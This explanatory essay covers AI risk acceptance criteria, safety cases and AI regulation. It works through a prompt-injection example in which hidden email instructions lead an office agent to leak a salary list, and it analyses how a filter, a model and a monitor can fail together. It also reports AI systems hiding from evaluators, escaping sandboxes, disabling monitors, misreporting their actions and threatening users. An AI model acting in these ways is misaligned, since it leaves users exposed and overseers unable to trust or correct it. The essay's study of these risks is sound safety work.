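No proof covers everything the office agent might write, so a company that lets it send email accepts some chance that a hidden instruction will make it leak the salary list. Suppose the best estimate is one harmful leak every four years. The company can't decide whether to use the agent from that estimate alone. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people whose salaries are on the list may disagree about that with those who want the agent to sort their inboxes.

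Ziosi and colleagues adapt a sequence from ISO standards in which an organisation sets its risk criteria during planning, before it analyses any risk, and later compares the results with those criteria. The order matters because an organisation that already knows its result can choose a limit just above it.

### Where to draw the line

An acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Four kinds are common, and each needs different evidence:

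| Criterion | Possible rule for the office agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | At most one harmful leak in ten years | An estimate of how often harm occurs and how bad it is |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Add safeguards until the next one costs grossly more than the harm it prevents | The cost and effect of each available safeguard |
| Marginal risk | No more leaks than the human assistants who did the work before | The same measurement for the agent and the assistants |
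| Capability threshold | Extra safeguards once the model is able to break into the payroll system | A test of the model's best performance |

An absolute threshold is the hardest kind to check, although it is the easiest to state. An agent that causes a harmful leak every four years clearly exceeds a limit of one every ten years, provided the estimate is right. The threshold should also specify whether the limit applies to each agent or to all agents together. If 1,000 companies each used an agent that just met the ten-year limit, they would still have about 100 harmful leaks a year in total.

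"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law, and a 1949 court case about a coal mine gave it its usual meaning. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a harmful leak costs $400,000 and happens once every four years, for an average of $100,000 a year. Having a person approve every attachment sent to a new address would cost $150,000 a year and prevent nine leaks in ten, saving $90,000. This measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but the law would probably require it, because a cost 1.7 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Taking email away from the agent altogether might cost $5 million a year to save $100,000, and the company could refuse that.

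Regulators can combine this rule with absolute limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally intolerable, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, employers must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This is difficult to apply to AI because nobody knows how much risk many of the newer safeguards remove.

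Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to the baseline, which is the risk that would exist without it. If human assistants used to cause a harmful leak every three years, an agent that leaks less often is an improvement. But few companies have logged their assistants' mistakes per task, so the baseline is often a guess. For misuse, the baseline is what a person could do with search engines, textbooks and other AI models, and it shifts as those models improve. If every developer compares its model with the least careful rival's, all of them can pass while the total risk rises.

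OpenAI used a comparison of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to reporting that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor at reporting honestly which actions it had taken and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. The comparison was enough to reject the new model, but it didn't show that the old one was good enough.

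### Why developers measure capability

Most developers' safety policies rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open new ones. Before release, a High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs them during development. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found a similar structure in three developers' policies. Those policies included tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities and conditions for halting if safeguards fell short.

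A pass mark based on what a model can do is more practical than one based on risk. To estimate the yearly risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, a developer would have to know how many people would try, how many of them would fail for other reasons, and how many deaths would follow, and there are few past cases to learn from. But the developer can test before release whether the model can plan the dangerous steps. A model that lacks the ability can't supply the help, so a low score is useful evidence if the testers brought out the model's best performance. With this kind of pass mark, the developer also doesn't have to publish how many deaths it considers acceptable.

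A capability threshold determines when safeguards are necessary, but not how good they must be. "Sufficiently minimize" has the same defect as "sufficiently strong", which the ISO/IEC drafting rules exclude from requirements because nobody can verify it. Capability is also a poor measure of the office agent's ordinary failures, since a weak model may be more likely than a strong one to mistake a hidden instruction for its user's request. OpenAI itself has found the framework inadequate, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting it in August.

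In a later proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared capability limits that society could raise as safety techniques improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross one. To place the limits, they favour perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

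$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower value is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, so it suits a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from such reasoning, so a model could become considerably more dangerous without its perplexity getting any closer to the limit. OpenAI has published its models' values, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't check them.

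### Combining the numbers

The estimate of one leak every four years came from a chain of numbers, all invented. Each year, 2,000 emails arrive with hidden instructions to send out the salary list. A filter misses 1 in 20 of them. The agent's model obeys 1 in 10, and a monitor, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, misses 1 in 20. Half of the leaks then do real harm. If the safeguards fail independently,

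$$2{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.25 \text{ harmful leaks a year}$$

Different kinds of evidence supply these inputs. Mail logs give the first number, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers may try more often next year. Adversarial tests give the three middle numbers, but only for the attackers they included. Past leaks from other companies might help estimate the last.

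If each of the five numbers could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 243. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so a fairer margin is a factor of about 12 either way, which means anywhere from one harmful leak in 48 years to three a year. A limit of one leak in ten years falls inside that range, so the company can't tell whether the agent meets it.

A worse problem is assuming that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the developers of the filter, the model and the monitor all trained them on the same collection of known attacks, and 1 attack in 100 uses a trick the collection lacks, such as instructions hidden in a scanned signature. All three safeguards miss these attacks. Each safeguard's overall miss rate can still match its test result, with the remaining misses spread independently over the other attacks. But the chance that all three fail rises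 from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 99, and the company should expect ten harmful leaks a year instead of one every four years.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often model it by assuming that a share $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats all of them. If each of $k$ safeguards fails with probability $p$, then roughly

$$P(\text{all fail}) = \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^k$$

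For safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 20, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is:

| Safeguards | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 140 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 196 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

When all four safeguards share a tenth of their failures, the fourth adds almost no protection. A developer could honestly report that each safeguard stops 95 per cent of attacks, and a reader who multiplied the failure rates would underestimate the share of attacks that get through by a factor of 800.

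The correct multiplication uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(F)\; P(M \mid F)\; P(R \mid F, M)$$

where $F$, $M$ and $R$ are failures of the filter, the model and the reviewing monitor. Testers therefore need the monitor's miss rate on attacks that have already beaten the other two. In the example with the scanned signature, the monitor catches 95 per cent of all attacks but only about 26 per cent of those that reach it. To find this out, testers have to attack the complete system. With 2,000 representative attacks, about 27 would reach the monitor and about 20 would get past it, which is enough to expose the problem.

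The remedy is to use safeguards that fail for different reasons. For example, a company could let its agent send attachments only to addresses already in the company's address book. This rule doesn't depend on what the attacker writes in the email, so it would help far more than a second monitor trained on the same attacks. Even if the rule failed 1 time in 20, say because someone had added a wrong address, it would cut the ten harmful leaks a year to about one every two years.

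Real AI systems have the same problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layered protections meant to reduce dependence on any single safeguard, and concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which models have tools. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. A model good enough at hacking to leave its sandbox may also be good enough to switch off the monitor, so both safeguards could fail for the same reason.

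Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. An assessor checking such a goal has to look for single causes behind several failures, which a list of each safeguard's miss rate doesn't show.

### The safety case

Some evidence can't be combined by multiplying numbers. A reviewer may have to weigh a proof about the agent's permissions, a red team's report, a month of logs and an expert's opinion of the monitor. A safety case organizes this evidence into a structured argument for a claim.

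*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the claim in a safety case as being that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That claim requires a criterion for acceptable safety and stated conditions of use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. So a safety case can't replace the decision about how much risk to accept.

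For the office agent, the main claim might be that it causes at most one harmful leak in ten years at this company, with these permissions. That claim depends on three smaller ones: planted text can reach the agent only through email and shared files, the complete system stops all but a stated share of attacks, and the company will notice if attacks become more frequent. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as access settings, adaptive tests or records from drills, and an explanation of why that evidence supports it. For example, a test against last year's attacks supports the claim about stopping attacks only if there is also a case that next year's attacks will be no better, which is doubtful.

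In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sort the main arguments for advanced AI into four kinds:

- **Inability**: the system can't cause the harm. The agent's account has no access to the salary list.
- **Control**: the system could cause the harm, but safeguards would prevent it, even if it tried.
- **Trustworthiness**: the system could cause the harm despite the safeguards, but it behaves as its developers intend.
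- **Deference**: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and humans have good reason to rely on them.

Inability arguments are the easiest to support but the first to fail as models improve. Control arguments need adaptive tests of the complete system, and they can fail if a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Trustworthiness arguments depend on tests of how a model tends to behave, which are weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Deference arguments rely on advisers who must first be shown to be credible, and an adviser built on the model being assessed could share its faults.

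Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and says a case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A full case could run to hundreds of pages.

Developers have since started to use the method. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage where a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

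*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should stop rewarding agents that exploit their test environment, use the models in training to attack their own sandboxes, and store records where agents can't alter them. A monitor should pause a run automatically before it leads to harm. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. Most of these are process requirements. They would make a run safer, but a developer could follow nearly all of them and still not know how often its agents escape.

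The guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, three days after publishing the guidelines. In November it said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage from training to release. Its own advisory group and a board committee may examine the decisions, and in ISO/IEC terms this is a first-party assessment.

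### A case written to persuade

Under the UK AI Security Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted, a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". An argument can be compelling without being valid, and the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. For example, a developer with 20 test results, 4 of them bad, can write a persuasive case that cites only the other 16 without stating anything false.

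This has happened in an industry with long experience of safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who developed STPA, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

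Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues recommend something similar, a "risk case" arguing against the system's safety, which reviewers read alongside the safety case. The people who write it would need the developer's data and enough time, and their pay shouldn't depend on the outcome. A standard could also require the developer to state, under each claim, what finding would refute it.

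One of OpenAI's outside assessments comes fairly close to this. On November 16, 2026, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the firms may see, including unfinished models, source code, training data and discussions with staff. Apollo's team of six will spend four months testing four claims, which thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions. A single confirmed attempt would refute this claim, so the assessors know what to look for.

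The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are better than no disclosure, but thezvi points out that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI also chose its own assessors, an arrangement regulators would normally avoid.

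### What current rules ask for

No rule in force contains anything like the office agent's clause, with a failure rate, a confidence level and a stated attacker. The closest texts ask for parts of it:

| Instrument | Failure modes | Failure probabilities | Tests against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | A structured search for systemic risks, with scenarios for each | An estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or in words | Red teaming is one of the listed methods, and safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure |
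| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI | A description of risk factors for AI in safety functions | No target rate for a learned component | A discussion of hostile inputs, without a test to pass |
| US voluntary cyber framework (2026) | None in the order behind it | None in the order behind it | A classified test of the model's skill as an attacker |

The EU code, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, goes furthest. Signatories must say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, normally by defining tiers of model capability, and must allow a safety margin. But each developer defines its own tiers and can estimate probability with a phrase such as "very unlikely", so two developers could both comply with very different limits.

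ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can inform readers but can't set requirements. It still helps an engineer who wants to put a neural network near a shut-off valve, because it also covers the option of surrounding an AI system with conventional safety functions, whose failure rates engineers can calculate. Most of what the office agent does has no equivalent safety function, though the address-book rule is a modest example of one.

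Illinois SB 315 relies on audits. If an audit's requirements come from the developer's own safety policy, the auditor can establish that the developer kept its promises, but not that the promises were strict enough. For example, an auditor might confirm that the office agent's developer ran every planned test, but never mention that the tests left out shared folders.

Developers have an incentive to use one process to comply with several laws, because it avoids duplicated work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both the systemic risks in the EU's AI Act and the catastrophic risks in California's law on frontier AI. The framework applies to models the company has released and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, to some internal models. A gap in a shared process, however, affects compliance with both laws.

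The American framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials completed it by its August deadline. Its threshold depends only on how well a model can attack computer systems, so an office agent built on a model below the threshold could still obey every hidden instruction it received. A model that exceeds the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model" rather than failing, and its developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create compulsory licences.

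### Who sets the mark and who gives the verdict

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the order gives the director of the National Security Agency overlapping authority to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. With no outside check, nobody is in a position to catch an error in the standard or in those decisions.

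The order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is less clear. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency build the benchmark and determine the threshold together, but the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. Grammatically, this seems to mean the threshold, but Liu takes it to mean the verdict on each model. On either reading, the NSA helps write the test, its director makes the final decision on at least part of the result, and the officials consulted have no veto.

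Secrecy makes this harder to correct. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. But if the benchmark is secret, outsiders can't tell where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

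Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would examine. They would be less independent of the NSA, the agency they would be checking, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which would designate them. Even so, a second group of experts with access to the classified data would probably catch some mistakes. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for trusted partners, which should be easier because those criteria needn't reveal any attack.

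The United States also has a civilian centre for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026, officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

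In November the Associated Press cited two former officials, also unnamed, who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). The centre had no permanent director and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics feared officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

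The Associated Press report contrasts CAISSI with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the measurements and sets national standards. A carmaker or a rival laboratory can challenge those measurements. The report doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding at CAISSI, but while its assessments stay unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether its conclusions have changed under the new arrangement.

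## Whether standards should wait for the evidence

A road safety agency that crashes a car into a wall has a fairly good idea what the measurements mean for the people inside. Nobody knows nearly as well what a test score means for the people who use an AI agent, and some conclude that binding standards should wait until somebody does. Their argument runs like this:

1. A performance standard fixes a test that products have to pass.
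2. A test that doesn't track harm gives false assurance and rewards developers for gaming it.
3. Today's AI tests don't reliably track harm.
4. So binding performance standards for AI should wait.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect and answer several arguments like this one. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kinds of rules until people understand the marginal risks of AI. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues took a milder position in a 2024 article, asking that risks meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Their position leaves room for lighter measures when the evidence is weaker.

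### Does a standard have to fix a test?

The ISO/IEC drafting rules support the first premise because they allow a requirement into a standard only if someone can verify it. If a clause limits the office agent to one unrequested file deletion per million tasks, a laboratory needs a test for that rate, and developers will build their agents to pass that test.

Many useful requirements don't need such a test, though. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process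 rules, since these can produce the missing understanding. An assessor can check whether a developer reported an incident within a week without knowing how often to expect incidents.

This reply narrows the argument for waiting but doesn't refute it, because the argument was only about performance standards. The argument also doesn't apply to some performance requirements, such as the rule that deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, because an assessor can verify compliance without testing the model.

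Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI policy has the order of standards and tests backwards. In other industries, people first agree on what a product must achieve and then evaluate products against that. In AI, developers and researchers publish evaluations first, and policymakers then treat them as standards. But these evaluations lack the consensus and subject expertise that give a standard its legitimacy. OpenAI, for example, cites its own work on child safety and election misinformation, including evaluations, to show that it is "leading the way in safety", even though both topics raise moral and political questions. And because nobody has agreed which evaluations suit which purpose, a developer can choose the ones that make its model look good.

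On this view, someone who waits for better tests still has to decide what the tests should measure. That is true of the office agent, since no experiment can settle whether last week's newsletter counts as a wanted file. But drafters also need test results to choose a sensible limit, so in practice they would have to alternate between deciding what to measure and running tests.

Abdu and Jacobs also examine Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aeroplanes and cars, and asked for money for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation. Their reading is debatable, because the passage they quote doesn't ask for a delay, but an opponent of regulation could easily use the passage to argue for one.

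### Is a bad test worse than none?

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, describes what happens when a measure becomes a target. Programmers write long, repetitive code if a company judges them by the number of lines they write. OpenAI disclosed that material from several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake, which may have contaminated its scores.

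Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI than elsewhere because a model can adapt to an evaluation without human involvement. This seems overstated, because a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and the result affects later models only if the developer trains on it or uses it to choose between versions. However, developers have strong commercial reasons to do both.

False assurance does damage when people take more risks with a product because it passed. Let $m$ be the share of dangerous agents that pass the test. Let $h_0$ be the harm a dangerous agent does when it has no certificate, and $h_1$ the harm it does once it has one and users trust it more. If agents that fail stay off the market, the test reduces harm only when

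$$m\,h_1 < h_0$$

Suppose a company gives an uncertified agent access to 10 folders and a certified one access to 30, and the wider access triples the harm a dangerous agent does. The test then reduces total harm only if it stops more than two-thirds of dangerous agents. The largest test suite in Kaur's analysis, with 2,100 prompts, passes about 12 per cent of models that fail on 1 prompt in 1,000. It would reduce harm from those models even if a certificate made each one up to eight times as harmful. But it passes 81 per cent of models that fail on 1 prompt in 10,000, and for those a 23 per cent rise in harm per model would cancel the benefit. A poor test can therefore be worse than none when failures are rare, but when they are more common this would happen only if people trusted certificates an unusual amount.

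David Manheim argued in 2023 that developers had no standard to test language models against, but he doesn't think people should stop testing until one exists. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, he argues that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both mistakes. Even a bad evaluation gives some information, especially to people who understand what it covered. In the formula, that understanding keeps $h_1$ close to $h_0$. A company that reads "no unrequested deletions in 3,000 tasks, all in tidy folders" has a good idea of what the evaluation didn't cover, such as untidy folders.

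A pass mark, however, reduces all that to "pass" or "fail". Manheim's argument therefore supports publishing imperfect evaluations more than it supports requiring products to pass them. He does say that results need a framework for how companies should respond, because information that changes nobody's actions has no value in the formal sense. But the response could be another round of testing rather than a ban.

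### Do today's tests track harm?

The third premise has a lot of support. Test tasks differ from real ones, some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that resists one attacker may fail against a more skilled one. According to Gasser and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that monitoring after release lacks validated methods and even a common vocabulary. Without such monitoring, hardly anyone can check whether agents with better test scores do less harm in use.

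The premise is still too broad. A trial at a few companies could measure the loss of wanted files directly, from logs and restore requests. This method works for failures that are fairly common, visible and recoverable, but we would learn little from it about rare disasters or determined attackers.

### Who would produce the evidence?

Even if all three premises were true, waiting would make sense only if the evidence were going to arrive. Casper and colleagues doubt that it will without help. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice will have little evidence to share even if it later wants to.

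Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals meant to produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15. The United Kingdom and the United States each met one, by having a national AI institute, though American states have passed AI laws since. Companies may object that so much paperwork is a burden, or that it will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer the first objection by noting that leading developers had already promised some of the most burdensome steps. To the second, they reply that if lawmakers later act because of the information, it will have served its purpose, which is a good answer for everyone else but won't reassure companies.

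Bommasani's group, which has since grown to 20 people, now holds a position close to this. It warns that acting early may bring ineffective or unnecessary measures, and that waiting may leave society vulnerable. It wants policy to help researchers gather evidence faster. It asks for incentives to test models before release, more disclosure to governments and the public, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers, who can lose their accounts for jailbreaking a model to study it.

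The group also suggests "if-then" rules, which set a response before the evidence comes in. For example, if logs show more than one unrequested deletion in 10,000 tasks, the agent must ask before it deletes anything. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about whether the deletions will ever exceed that rate.

The two sides still disagree mostly about how much proof a restrictive rule needs. Casper and colleagues fear that demanding strong proof helps industry stall, and quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also report that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties it didn't disclose. The group's later statement does list such ties, which are a reason to check an argument but don't make it wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because the US Surgeon General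 had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry was therefore denying evidence that existed, whereas for many AI failures the evidence doesn't exist yet.

### Aircraft and cigarettes

American aviation had safety rules long before it had good failure data. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Department of Commerce power to rate aircraft for airworthiness and examine pilots, at a time when the country's airlines carried only a few thousand passengers a year. The act also required the department to investigate accidents and publish their causes. The one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures was introduced roughly six decades later.

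A second rule encouraged pilots to report near misses. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly crashed on the same approach, but the warning never went beyond their own company. The Federal Aviation Administration then offered pilots limited protection from penalties if they reported their mistakes, and in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do show what goes wrong. An AI version would need stronger rules on logging, because an AI failure such as a missing contract is much easier to overlook than a plane crash.

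The cigarette test shows the risk of standardizing a measurement too early. From 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission let cigarette makers advertise tar and nicotine figures measured by a standard smoking machine, which took identical puffs from every brand. People who switched to "light" cigarettes took bigger puffs and covered the ventilation holes with their fingers or lips, so they inhaled much more than the machine measured. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had made smoking meaningfully less deadly. The commission withdrew its guidance in 2008.

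Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over, as Gasser and colleagues recount. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. But the emissions limit made the deception illegal, and European regulators responded by keeping the limit and adding tests on real roads.

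The aviation rules required information about aircraft in use, so they improved as reports of accidents and near misses came in. The cigarette test used laboratory figures and had no way to correct them. These are only a few cases, and someone else could pick others, but they fit the view that reporting duties can come early and numerical pass marks need more care.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act has ended up waiting for standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard under the Act is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. The European Commission first checks that the finished standard reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

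The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, well before the Act was adopted. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, noted that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time because so many groups have to agree. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in its public comment round skips the formal vote, and the comments go into the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

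The first standard to come out, EN 18286, covers process, specifically quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company could probably meet EN 18286 without learning how often its agent fails.

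Other standards were still drafts in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a measure achieves a stated goal related to a vulnerability. Of these drafts, it comes closest to having a clause about attacks. It reached the comment stage more than eight months late, and its publication is listed for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, was more than 15 months late, and its publication is listed for May 2027.

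The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. The maker of an office agent that ranks job applicants gets 16 more months to comply. An agent that only tidies folders probably isn't high-risk.

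Late standards were one stated reason for this. The amending law, which the European Union published in July 2026, cites "the delayed preparation of standards" in its second recital. The text from the Council of the European Union also cites delays in setting up the national arrangements for oversight and conformity assessment. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have standards, specifications and guidelines before the duties began. In this account, the problem was that companies lacked technical solutions for complying, not that researchers lacked evidence about failures. The European case therefore shows how long consensus takes, but only weakly supports the view that the science has to come first.

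According to an EU document on the Austrian Parliament's website, the original proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. That would have given any company that wanted the duties to start later a reason to slow the drafting. The final law has fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready, which leaves companies little time to apply them. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to harmonised status. If the logging standard comes out on time and takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before December 2027.

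The postponed duties include automatic logging, so the EU has also delayed a source of evidence that would help it write better standards. It could have started the logging duty earlier than the rest.

### What the disagreement turns on

Suppose good evidence is $T$ years away. A standard written now turns out badly with probability $q$. A good one prevents harm $B$ a year in the meantime, and a bad one does damage $D$ a year until someone removes it after $L$ years. Roughly, acting now is better if

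$$(1-q)\,B\,T > q\,D\,L$$

If a standard is as likely to be good as bad, and a bad one does as much damage each year as a good one prevents, then setting a standard now is worth the risk when the wait for evidence is longer than a bad standard would last ($T > L$). If the evidence is five years away, that justifies a standard that expires after three years, but not one that would last 42 years, as the cigarette test did. If three standards in four would turn out badly, the evidence would have to be more than nine years away to justify even the three-year standard.

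How soon evidence arrives without rules depends on the kind of evidence. Companies sometimes disclose a great deal voluntarily, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face, when it published a technical report and let METR investigate. Ordinary failures attract less effort. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product whose terms barred the school from any "test or review" of the system. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, but a buyer with less legal expertise might not have noticed it. US federal agencies, by contrast, must test high-impact AI before they use it and monitor it afterwards, and their contracts must allow them to do so. Without rules like these, $T$ could be very long for a routine figure such as the rate of deleted contracts.

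Drafters have more control over how long a bad standard lasts. Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to carry a sunset clause, so that a test lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. They also point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which has makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for making and validating later changes. A sunset clause could leave a gap if nobody finishes the review in time, and companies that have designed their products around the old test will lobby to keep it. Even so, it greatly reduces the harm from an early mistake.

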